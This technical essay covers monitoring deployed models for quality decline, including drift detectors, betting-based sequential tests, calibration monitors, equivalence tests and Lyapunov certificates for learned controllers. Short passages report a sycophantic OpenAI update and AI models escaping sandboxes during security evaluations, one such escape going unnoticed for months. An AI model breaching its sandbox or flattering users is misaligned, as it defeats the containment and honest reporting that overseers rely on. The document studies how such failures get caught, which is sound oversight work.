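To find out how common such decline is, researchers need a set of models that they did not choose because something had gone wrong. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, combined four kinds of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained the model on a year of data, tested it some time later, and divided its mean squared error by the error at the time of training:

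relative error = MSE(t + age) / MSE(t)

"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" reports that quality declined with age in 91% of model-dataset pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed quickly. One neural network predicted well for a year before its error rose sharply, while a simpler model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. A year of good readings therefore did not guarantee that either model would stay accurate, and the data alone did not determine which would fail.

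In a third pattern, the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened. A dashboard showing only the median would look reassuring even as individual predictions became less reliable. Plotting the two percentiles as well would have shown the change.

The 91% figure describes models that looked fit for deployment, because the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes and pairs that predicted poorly at the start. Eleven of the 32 datasets are share prices, and the relative error does not adjust for the price level. If a share doubles in price while a model's percentage error stays the same, the model's squared error quadruples, so some of the apparent ageing may just reflect rising share prices. The results also come from simulations in which nobody retrained the models or acted on their predictions, so they don't show the effects of corrections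 or feedback.

### Which failures become public

OpenAI's sycophantic update and the six faults and changes in Anthropic's two Claude cases were mostly abrupt. They are good evidence that metrics can miss a problem or average it away, but weak evidence about slow trends. Even a week-to-week comparison could have caught them with a suitable metric. The goblin and clinical-model cases better support the claim about gradual change. But the goblin case involves a harmless habit over a handful of releases, and the clinical-model case concerns fixed formulas in a changing world more than systems whose own behaviour changes.

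These cases are also known only because someone eventually noticed them. Suppose there are 100 sudden failures and 100 slow ones, and people discover 90% of the sudden ones but only 10% of the slow ones. The published record would then contain nine sudden failures for every slow one, although both kinds are equally common. Companies also don't publish reports about steady metrics when nothing was wrong. The published record can therefore show that steady metrics can hide a failure, but not how often they do.

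A retrospective audit partly avoids this problem because it examines every run, whether or not anyone complained. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the audit covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents spanning six runs.

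According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, the incidents might have gone unrecorded for longer. Anthropic's disabled classifiers have also led it to think it more likely that there are other gaps it does not know about, according to The Next Web.

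### The price of watching more closely

More metrics and lower thresholds would catch more of these failures, but they would also produce false alarms. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. Suppose that a team makes 50 such changes a year and tests each with 20 evaluations on three models, which gives 3,000 comparisons. If none of the changes does any harm, chance alone will produce these alarms:

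| Fall that triggers an alarm | False alarms a year | Tasks per version to catch a 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 68 | 3,800 |
| 3 standard errors | 4 | 6,500 |
| 4 standard errors | 0.1 | 9,900 |

The last column again assumes a success rate of about 80% and a 90% chance of detection. Moving from two standard errors to three requires 70% more tasks but removes 94% of the false alarms. That is probably worthwhile for an automatic evaluation. It is harder to do with user complaints, because a team cannot choose how many it receives.

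To look for misuse in the contractors' conversations, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the human side of every exchange. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and harmless uses. Nearly all the flags were false alarms as far as misuse was concerned, but sorting them by origin left few enough for people to read.

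Vela and colleagues' results suggest that alarms based on changes in the data would often be false as well. Their models of patient traffic and weather had nearly the same error for several years even though the data shifted.

OpenAI has committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good. That rule could have stopped the sycophantic update in April 2025. But human judgement can also be wrong, so the rule could block good updates too. To estimate that risk, OpenAI would need to know how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

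## Statistical tests for drift in production

A team that checks more metrics more often needs tests that keep false alarms rare no matter how often it checks. Statisticians have recently developed several such tests, but they detect different kinds of change, so the team first has to decide which kind matters.

### Inputs, correct answers and errors

A model's risk is its average loss, which for a right-or-wrong task is its error rate:

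risk = Σ P(x) · error(x)

Here P(x) is the share of inputs of kind x, and error(x) is the model's error rate on them. Suppose that 80% of the questions put to a support chatbot are routine and 20% are unusual. Its risk can change, or fail to change, in several ways:

| What changes | Routine / unusual questions | Errors on each | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% / 20% | 5% / 30% | 10% |
| Inputs | 60% / 40% | 5% / 30% | 15% |
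| Correct answers | 80% / 20% | 15% / 30% | 18% |
| Both | 90% / 10% | 5% / 55% | 10% |

In the third row, the company might have changed its refund policy, which made some old answers wrong. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) calls a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers "concept drift", which is the usual term. The chatbot still receives the same questions and gives the same replies, so no test that uses only inputs and outputs can detect the problem. In the last row, the risk stays level even though the chatbot now fails on most unusual questions.

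Teams can compare inputs or outputs over time without labels, which are the correct answers to each case. To measure performance or concept drift, they need labels or an assumption that takes their place. Labels are often expensive or late. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that drift detectors based on error rates need labels, while those based on the distribution of the inputs do not.

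### ADWIN and its disappearing baseline

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the length of its own window. The window grows while nothing seems to change. After each new reading, ADWIN looks for a place to cut the window so that the older and newer parts have clearly different averages. For readings between 0 and 1, the simplest version requires a gap larger than

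√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1

The two parts contain n0 and n1 readings, n is their sum, and δ sets the sensitivity. If ADWIN finds such a cut, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

Until the first alarm, ADWIN keeps its oldest data and works like a fixed baseline, so it can detect slow trends. The model in the earlier example has 1,000 checked requests a day and an error rate that starts at 10% and rises by about 0.02 percentage points a day. With δ = 0.05 and no noise, the first alarm comes after about 149 days, when the two halves of the window average 10.7% and 12.2%. ADWIN then drops the older half, and the newer half becomes the baseline. The next alarm comes about 75 days later, again with a gap of 1.5 points. After a year the error rate is 17%, but the gap at each alarm has been only about 1.5 points. A team that uses ADWIN should therefore record the average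 at every alarm and compare it with the first one.

ADWIN accepts any numerical reading, including a model's confidence, so it can also run without labels. But Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that its guarantee against false alarms covers only a single window, while the number of comparisons keeps growing with the stream. Ordinary tests have the same problem when repeated. A team that runs an independent test at the 5% level every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

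### Testing by betting

A newer family of tests avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler bets against the claim that a model's risk is at most some promised level c. The stake M starts at 1, and each case has a loss z between 0 and 1:

M(t) = M(t−1) × (1 + λ(z(t) − c))

The gambler must choose the size of the bet, λ, between 0 and 1/c before seeing the loss. With c = 8% and λ = 1, every error multiplies the stake by 1.92 and every correct answer multiplies it by 0.92. If the true risk is exactly 8%, the average factor is 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the risk is 15%, the average factor is 1.07. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm probability α of 5%.

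To see why this works at every moment, suppose that the risk never exceeds c and that the gambler stops on reaching 20. No bet has a positive expected gain, so the expected stake is never more than 1. Because stakes cannot be negative, if more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20, the average stake would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The probability of *ever* raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the team checks after every case and keeps checking indefinitely. Jean Ville proved this in 1939. Statisticians call this running evidence an e-process. The stake here is a supermartingale, a process that also appears in certificates for noisy controllers.

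The gambler may use any past data to choose λ. A poor choice does not cause extra false alarms, but it can cause long delays. With λ = 1 and a risk of 15%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 110 cases. But if the model first handles 1,000 cases at a risk of 5%, the gambler loses about 4.6% of the stake per case and ends up with almost nothing. Getting back to 1 would then take about 1,700 cases at 15%.

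### Current risk and average risk

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to test whether the risk, meaning the expected loss given everything seen so far, is at most a threshold c at every moment. The test makes no assumption about how the data shift and allows cases to depend on one another, but it requires a loss with fixed bounds and a label after each decision.

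Their default bet grows with the gap between the average past loss and c, and it is zero while that average is below c. This protects the stake in good times, but it also brings in the slowness of a running average. If the risk is 5% for 1,000 cases and then 15%, the average passes 8% when

(50 + 0.15n) / (1,000 + n) = 0.08

This gives n = 429. For those 429 cases the gambler would typically bet nothing, although the current risk is nearly twice the promised level. The wait increases with the length of the good period:

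| Cases at 5% | Further cases at 15% before the average passes 8% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 429 |
| 10,000 | 4,286 |
| 100,000 | 42,857 |

A sliding window reduces this delay. If it only sets the bet, it leaves the guarantee intact. Timans and colleagues tested windows on three streams. In one, a classifier of everyday photographs received a growing share of pictures of house numbers. The second contained satellite images of places whose use changed over five years, and the third came from a ship's gas turbine that was slowly wearing out. They set both c and α to 10% and monitored many settings of each model's decision threshold. For comparison, they also raised an alarm whenever a plain average of past losses passed 10%:

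| Stream | Window | Delay, plain average | Settings with any false alarm, plain average | Delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 408 | 14% | 563 |
| Photographs | 50 | 77 | 79% | 349 |
| Satellite images | None | 166 | 4% | 262 |
| Satellite images | 50 | 101 | 7% | 239 |
| Turbine | None | 1,373 | 0% | 1,416 |
| Turbine | 50 | 146 | 54% | 394 |

Each delay is the average number of cases between the true risk passing 10% and the alarm. The betting method produced no false alarms in these runs. The window made little difference for the satellite images but cut the turbine delay by 72%. The guarantee applies to each setting separately, so it does not protect a team that watches many settings and acts on the first alarm.

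### Monitoring with few labels

Some drift tests use a running average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the average risk since deployment ever exceeds the initial risk by more than a stated tolerance, following a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. An average is reasonable for their goal of detecting lasting damage rather than momentary violations, but it is a poor choice for slow drift. If risk rises in a straight line from the day of deployment, the average rises only half as far as the current risk, so it takes twice as long to reach any limit.

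The method's advantage is that it needs few labels. A second model supplies provisional labels for the rest, and the real labels correct its mistakes:

estimated risk = average provisional loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − provisional loss) on labelled cases

Suppose the provisional labels give an error rate of 6% on the unlabelled cases and 7% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 10%. Adding the 3-point difference to 6% gives an estimate of 9%. The full method also adjusts the weight given to the provisional labels, using only earlier data. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, provided that both groups of cases are random draws from the same stream. A team therefore cannot use only the cases that users complained about as its labelled sample.

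The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average risk that holds at all times with a chosen probability. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the initial risk plus the tolerance. In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. An image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its risk passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a version that used only the labelled cases. A method that used no labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the test.

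Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. From step 200, they added questions it could not answer correctly. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with provisional labels and 530 without them. The alarm came earlier with a better second model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small Qwen model.

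Each alarm thus needed 30 to 80 fewer labelled cases, but a second model had to run on 15 cases at every step. A weak second model could lengthen the delay. Provisional labels widen the range of values each estimate can take, which loosens the bound, so they help only if they reduce the noise enough to outweigh this. The researchers also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25% by default, which is high if an alarm takes a product offline.

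### Monitoring calibration

Farran instead tests the claim that a model's calibration has not changed. For each case, the monitor records the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. These values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is well calibrated, but too many fall near the two ends if it is overconfident. The monitor then ranks each new value among all those so far. As long as calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets that some ranks will turn up more often than others cannot expect to profit.

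Because a change could begin at any time, the monitor divides the initial stake among all possible starting points. The bet that begins at case τ gets 1/(τ(τ+1)) of the stake, so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, and the third 1/12. Losses during a long quiet period therefore do not use up the money reserved for later bets, but those bets start very small. The bet that begins at case 2,500 must grow 125-million-fold to reach 20 by itself, which on a logarithmic scale takes about six times as much evidence as growing from 1 to 20.

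Farran simulated 10,000 streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it:

| | Calibration monitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, sudden change | 77 | 27 |
| Delay, gradual change over 500 cases | 189 | 27 |
| Delay, change spreading in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |
| Streams with a false alarm | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Both detectors found the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster and raised fewer false alarms, but its false alarm rate of 0.9% applies only to a stable period of 2,500 cases, whereas the calibration monitor's limit of 5% holds for a period of any length. Four of the other six detectors that Farran tested, all at their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams.

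The calibration monitor may never raise an alarm if a model changes gradually after a long stable period. The monitor compares each new value with earlier ones, and as these come to include values recorded after the change, the ranks even out again and the signal fades. A long stable history also makes the betting rule slower to adapt. The monitor raises alarms when calibration improves, and it does not detect poor calibration that was present from the start. It needs the true outcomes, and its guarantee assumes that cases are independent, which seasonal patterns would violate.

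### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The arrival of COVID-19 was a natural test for detectors that use no labels. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image. The researchers compared its performance with three drift detectors:

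- An image detector compressed each X-ray to 512 numbers with a neural network.
- An output detector used only the classifier's 14 predictions.
- A combined detector used both.

Each detector then used the same statistical test to check whether an earlier and a later set of images came from the same distribution. In the pandemic analysis, the researchers sampled 500 images from each of two periods, normally 30 days long and 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward in time.

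The classifier's AUC stayed nearly flat through the first wave of COVID-19. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Radiologists could see the change, since a formerly uncommon pattern was appearing in many X-rays and fewer patients were coming in with other diseases. AUC was therefore a poor proxy for data drift. It was also an imperfect measure of performance here, because a program had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and a change in the reports could have affected the labels too.

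Similarly, when the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, performance figures averaged over all findings moved by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings moved more, but monitoring all of them would be noisy.

The detectors were much more sensitive to some changes than others. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined detector caught the change when 5% of the later set was replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. When the researchers replaced part of the later set with images of men, 4,000 images were enough to detect the change once the replaced share reached 40%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even at 50%. Samples of 500 had been enough to detect the pandemic, so success with one kind of drift is weak evidence that a test will detect another.

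Input drift is arguably harmless if performance holds up, as it did for some of Vela and colleagues' models. Kore and colleagues largely agree. They write that if labels are prompt and perfect and performance has not changed, drift detection isn't needed for safety, though it may help people understand the model.

However, labels are rarely that good. Suppose an alert is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men. The overall error rate is 9.2%. If the proportions reverse, it rises to 18.8%. A hospital that still checks 90 men and 10 women every month will keep measuring about 9.2%, and only a change in the inputs will reveal that its sample is out of date. The paper has a similar example, but its totals do not follow from its counts. An input alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to collect new labels. Retraining because of the alarm alone could replace a model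 that still works.

### What a silent test can rule out

In a recent hospital study, a statistical test failed to detect a trend. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated label-free monitoring of two commercial X-ray products at two NHS trusts. The system tracked the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers accepted those outputs. Four readers at each trust judged 18 cases in each of ten sessions.

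At the second trust, a regression over all four readers found that acceptance rose from session to session (p = 0.020), with the fitted rate increasing from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. But CUSUM charts, which follow one reader at a time, stayed within their limits for all four. Luis and colleagues concluded from the charts that no shift in behaviour was statistically confirmed. A safer conclusion is that 180 decisions per reader were too few for the charts to confirm one. Without labels, the researchers also could not tell whether the readers were trusting the products too much or had learned when the products were right. The raw data on images and outputs from that trust expired after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them, so nobody could look for a longer trend.

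A test's power against a change of a given size is the probability that it raises an alarm when that change has occurred. Suppose a team compares two equally large samples with an ordinary test at the 5% level, and the error rate has risen from 10% to 12%. With 500 cases in each sample, the power is only 17%. If the team initially considered this rise and no change equally likely, the absence of an alarm should lower its probability of a rise from 50% to just 47%. With 4,000 cases in each sample, the power is 82%, and the absence of an alarm should lower that probability to 16%. Because the test limits false alarms, an alarm is some evidence of a change even when the power is unknown. But the strength of the evidence from the absence of an alarm depends on the power, which many monitoring tools do not report.

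To claim that nothing important has changed, the team needs an equivalence test, the kind of reversed test that Dixon and Pechmann used for trends in animal populations. The team states the largest change it would accept, say two percentage points, then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −2 and +2 points. A team worried only about deterioration can check just the upper end.

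These are the figures for an error rate that starts at 10%:

| Cases in each sample | Power of an ordinary test against a 2-point rise | Interval when both samples have the same error rate | Chance of passing the equivalence test if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17% | ±3.1 points | 0% |
| 2,000 | 52% | ±1.6 points | 36% |
| 4,000 | 82% | ±1.1 points | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99% | ±0.7 points | over 99% |

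With 500 cases, the ordinary test would usually find no significant difference, and a team might take that as a sign that nothing had drifted. But the equivalence test could not pass at that sample size, even if the two samples had identical error rates. The team has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it could always choose one wide enough to pass.

Betting also works in reverse. Timans and colleagues describe a gambler who bets that the risk is below c:

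M(t) = M(t−1) × (1 + λ(c − z(t)))

Now correct answers increase the stake, and when it reaches 20 the team can claim that the risk is at most c, with at most a 5% chance of making that claim wrongly. With c = 8% and the best fixed bet, this typically takes about 430 cases if the true risk is 5%, and about 1,800 if it is 6.5%. The team can check the stake after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

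The claim applies to future cases only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. If the distribution may shift, evidence accumulated from last month's cases does not guarantee anything about next month's risk.

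## Lyapunov certificates for learned controllers

Unlike a drift test, a Lyapunov function can guarantee how a system will behave, but finding one requires equations for how the system moves. Engineers have such equations for pendulums, drones and cars, and they increasingly control these machines with neural networks that map the machine's state to an action. For small systems with these learned controllers, software can now find a Lyapunov function and prove that it is valid.

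### The theorem and its proof

Let the system be x(t+1) = f(x(t)), with f continuous and the equilibrium at zero. Choose a continuous function V and a number c > 0, and let Ω be the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c. Lyapunov's theorem requires Ω to be bounded and V to meet three conditions:

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in Ω

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in Ω except 0

Zero is then asymptotically stable, and every path that starts in Ω converges to it. The proof takes four steps:

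1. If x is in Ω, then V(f(x)) < V(x) ≤ c, so the next state is in Ω too. The path never leaves.
2. V falls at every step but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit L ≥ 0.
3. Suppose L were positive. The path would stay forever among states with L ≤ V ≤ c. This set is closed and bounded and excludes zero, so the fall V(x) − V(f(x)) has a smallest value m > 0 on it. After more than c/m steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L = 0, and since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the state converges to it.
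4. For any small distance ε, let v be the lowest value of V among states in Ω at least ε from zero. A path that starts close enough to zero has V < v, and because V never rises, the path never gets as far away as ε.

The third step guarantees something about all future steps, which a log of shrinking steps does not provide. The condition V(x) > 0 is equally important. In the earlier example, where a hidden part x2 grew by 2% a step, x1² falls at every step if there is no noise. But x1² is not a Lyapunov function, because it is zero whenever x1 is zero, however large x2 has become.

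In continuous time, V must also have continuous derivatives. Dahleh and colleagues note that continuity is enough in discrete time, which suits neural networks whose outputs have kinks.

### Two starts on either side of a boundary

The rule x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³ has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1. With V = x²,

V(next) = V(now) × ((1 + x²)/2)²

V therefore falls exactly when 0 < |x| < 1. Any c below 1 gives a valid Ω, so every trajectory that starts with |x| < 1 converges to zero. Trajectories that start with |x| > 1 move away from zero, so the region of attraction is exactly |x| < 1. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) finds the same region for the continuous-time system dx/dt = −x + x³.

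Here are two paths that start close together:

| Step | Start at 0.999 | Start at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 1.033 |
| 8 | 0.786 | 1.314 |
| 10 | 0.447 | 3.77 |
| 12 | 0.144 | 11,679 |

The distance from 1 roughly doubles at each step, but it starts so small that both paths look level. In the first step, V falls by 0.2% on one path and rises by 0.2% on the other. A team with slightly noisy readings could not tell at step 3 which path would escape, whereas the condition |x| < 1 determines this before the first step.

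### When V merely does not rise

If V never rises but sometimes stays the same, the path still cannot leave Ω. It therefore remains bounded, but it need not converge. For example, under the rule x(t+1) = −x(t), V = x² is constant and the state switches sign at every step.

LaSalle's principle recovers convergence in some of these cases. An invariant set is one that a path never leaves once it is inside. If V never rises and the path stays bounded, the path converges to the largest invariant set among the states where V does not change. Take the system

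x1(t+1) = x2(t)

x2(t+1) = 0.5x1(t)

With V = x1² + x2², each step changes V by −0.75x1². From the start (0, 1), V takes the values 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. V stays constant over any step that starts with x1 at zero. But x2 becomes the next x1, so x1 can stay at zero only if x2 is also zero. The equilibrium is therefore the only invariant set with x1 at zero, and every path converges to it.

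A pendulum with friction behaves similarly. Its energy stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when its speed is zero, then gravity sets it moving again. It can stay at rest only at one of its two equilibria, so it must converge to one of them, though LaSalle's principle does not determine which.

Sometimes the invariant set is larger than the target. Tedrake describes a controller that swings up a pole on a moving cart by giving the pole the energy it would have at rest upright. The squared energy error never rises, but LaSalle's principle guarantees only that the energy converges to that value, and a pole with that energy can still be swinging. A second controller has to take over near the top to balance it.

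### Training a controller and a certificate together

There is no general recipe for writing down V, so researchers train it as a second neural network alongside the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a typical loop:

1. Sample states and train both networks to reduce the average of max(0, V(next) − V(now) + δ), where δ is a safety margin.
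2. Search for counterexamples, which are states where V fails to fall, and add them to the training data.
3. Give both networks to a verifier, which tries to prove that V falls at every state in the region.
4. If the proof fails, add the verifier's counterexamples and train again.

Their best design for V keeps it between two quadratic functions that are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. V therefore has the same properties whatever its weights are, and the verifier only has to check that V decreases over time. Training both networks from random weights often fails, so the controller first learns to imitate a standard linear controller. V is then trained for that controller, and finally both networks are trained together.

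Random sampling alone is a poor way to find counterexamples. If someone tried to certify the cubic rule for |x| up to 1.001, only 0.1% of that range would violate the condition, and 500 random samples would miss the violation 61% of the time. A gradient search repeatedly moves each sample in the direction that raises V(next) − V(now). It reaches the violation from any start with |x| above 0.73, so ten random starts would miss it only 4% of the time. From smaller values of |x|, the search moves to zero, where V(next) − V(now) has another local maximum.

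Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, improve the choice of samples with a theorem by Zubov. It describes a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 in the rest of the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the edge. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a × total of |x|ᵖ along the future path)

where a and p are positive constants. Paths that never return have an infinite total, which tanh turns into 1. A network that approximates W therefore provides a running estimate of the region of attraction, and the first stage of training draws samples from both inside and outside it. The software also enlarges the training area to include the farthest points that returning paths reach. The second stage removes counterexamples.

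Li and colleagues tested the stages separately on a pole balanced on a cart. After the first stage alone, every trained controller passed a test on simulated paths, but none passed verification, because V still did not decrease at some states. The controllers may well have been stable, but they lacked a valid certificate, and testing on simulated paths could not provide one.

### Checking every state

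A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one between the states it sampled. Verifiers cover those unsampled states by checking whole boxes of states at once.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers search for a state that breaks the condition, and the condition holds if they prove that no such state exists. One solver, dReal, calculates a range for each box of states that is guaranteed to contain every change in V. If the whole range is negative, the box passes. Otherwise dReal splits the box and tries again, down to a minimum size. For the cubic rule and x between 0.5 and 0.6, V(next) is at most 0.166 and V(now) is at least 0.25, so V falls by at least 0.084 throughout the box and the box passes without a split.

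A mixed-integer program searches a box for the worst case, which is the largest value of V(next) − V(now). It suits networks made of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A yes-or-no variable records which of these each unit does. Fixing these variables makes the network linear and easy to optimise, but twenty undecided units allow about a million combinations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enclose the machine's nonlinear equations between linear bounds, so their program calculates an upper limit on the worst case, and the box passes if that limit is negative.

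Bound-propagation tools such as α,β-CROWN compute a guaranteed range for a network's output over a box of inputs. They work layer by layer, bounding each curved function above and below with straight lines, and split the box if the output range is too wide. In continuous time, the rate of change of V is its gradient multiplied by the system's motion, so Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to handle the derivatives of common network functions. They identify the difficulty of bounding products with straight lines as the main obstacle in higher dimensions.

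All three kinds of tool are conservative. A box that passes is safe, but a box with no real counterexample can still fail because the bounds are too loose.

If V falls everywhere in a box, the certificate still covers only a set Ω inside it, because a path can leave the box while V is falling. Ω consists of the states in the box where V is at most c. In discrete time, a path could also jump over the edge of the box in one step, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli take a larger box that contains every possible next state and set c below the lowest value of V in the strip between the two boxes.

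### The area next to the equilibrium

The change in V is zero at the equilibrium and tiny nearby, so even slightly loose bounds on it include zero. For the cubic rule on a box from 0 to h, V(next) can be as high as (0.5h + 0.5h³)² and V(now) as low as 0. These extremes occur at different states, but interval arithmetic combines them and gets a positive upper bound for every h. dReal could therefore keep splitting boxes without ever verifying the one that touches zero.

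Algebra solves the problem here. The ratio of the next x to the current x is 0.5 + 0.5x², which is at most 0.505 when |x| ≤ 0.1, so V falls by at least 74% at each step there. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use the same idea in several dimensions. Inside a small ball, they replace the system with its linear part, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, and calculate the radius within which the linear part outweighs the nonlinear terms. They use dReal to check everything outside the ball.

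For a magnetically levitated iron ball, the area Hu and colleagues excluded had a radius of 0.04 in scaled units, and their local argument covered a radius of 0.062. But they estimated the curvature from sampled points, so the proof depends partly on sampling. If the true curvature were more than 1.54 times their estimate, the local argument would no longer cover the excluded area. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) avoids a separate local function by building into V a quadratic term chosen so that V must fall near the equilibrium.

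The other option is to leave the area out. Li and colleagues prove that every certified path enters a small set around the equilibrium in finite time and stays there. In their examples, this set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small area and point out that the result does not establish asymptotic stability.

Staying very close to the target is good enough for many machines, but the excluded area can hide a basic mistake. Li and colleagues examined the published controllers from an earlier method and found that none gave the correct action at the target. In one task, the controller should have applied no force there, but it applied 0.37 out of a permitted maximum of 1. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and no Lyapunov function could have certified convergence to it.

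### What researchers have certified so far

The results of Li and colleagues show how quickly verification becomes harder as the state gains dimensions:

| System | Dimensions | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard test systems | 2 | Paths reach a small set around the equilibrium | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Paths reach a small set around the equilibrium | 21 hours |
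| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Paths never leave a certain region | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in space | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated paths converged | – |

On the two-dimensional systems dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours, and it returned no answer for the cart. The certified regions were also larger than those of earlier methods. For a pendulum with a strong motor, the average area was 2,947, compared with 488 for the best earlier method. For the cart the volumes were 306 and 0.93, though the earlier method succeeded in only one run out of five. (The earlier methods worked in discrete time, so the comparison is not exact.)

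For the planar quadrotor, the proof covers only a very thin band at the edge of the region. It shows that paths stay inside the region but doesn't show that they converge. A much larger region, about 150,000 times the size of the best earlier one, has been checked only by a search for counterexamples, which found none.

In twelve dimensions, a million independent random starts without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than about three starts in a million fail. That is strong evidence about typical starts, but it does not rule out a small dangerous region. Longer searches also often found states where V did not decrease.

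The other recent proofs concern two or three dimensions. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos certified regions for two systems in the plane. For one of them, a standard oscillator, the certified region came close to the true region of attraction. Their method uses dReal to check a small square around each accepted point on a 50-by-50 grid. That grid has 2,500 points, but a six-dimensional grid with 50 points along each axis would have 15.6 billion.

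Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified a pendulum in about four minutes on average and a car following a circular path in under three, including training. After the first proof, they checked successive rings around the original region without retraining. For the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic V. But the quadratic V did better for the car, with 56 against 24, because a more flexible V can fit the training region closely and still do worse beyond it.

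Hu and colleagues started with a list of terms that might appear in the equations, which were not assumed to be fully known, and estimated the coefficients from 50 to 300 measurements. They then certified controllers for a pendulum and two three-dimensional systems. For the levitated ball, the checked area allowed the air gap to vary by 1.5 millimetres around a target of 7 millimetres.

### Probability instead of proof

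To handle larger systems, *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses statistics to estimate the largest rate of change of V in the region, instead of proving that V falls everywhere. If the largest rate is negative, V falls throughout the region.

They start many noisy gradient searches for states where V falls most slowly or rises, divide the results into blocks, and keep the highest rate of change of V in each block. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes how these values should be distributed. Under certain conditions, the distribution has a finite upper end point, which is the worst case. They estimate this end point and its uncertainty, and accept the region if the upper confidence bound is below zero. The area next to the equilibrium needs a separate analysis.

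In a two-dimensional test, an exact method for polynomial systems certified 95% of the true region of attraction. With the same V, the statistical method accepted 83% at 99% confidence. Zanotta and colleagues got only 37% with their own simpler V, so the choice of V mattered more than the switch from proof to statistics.

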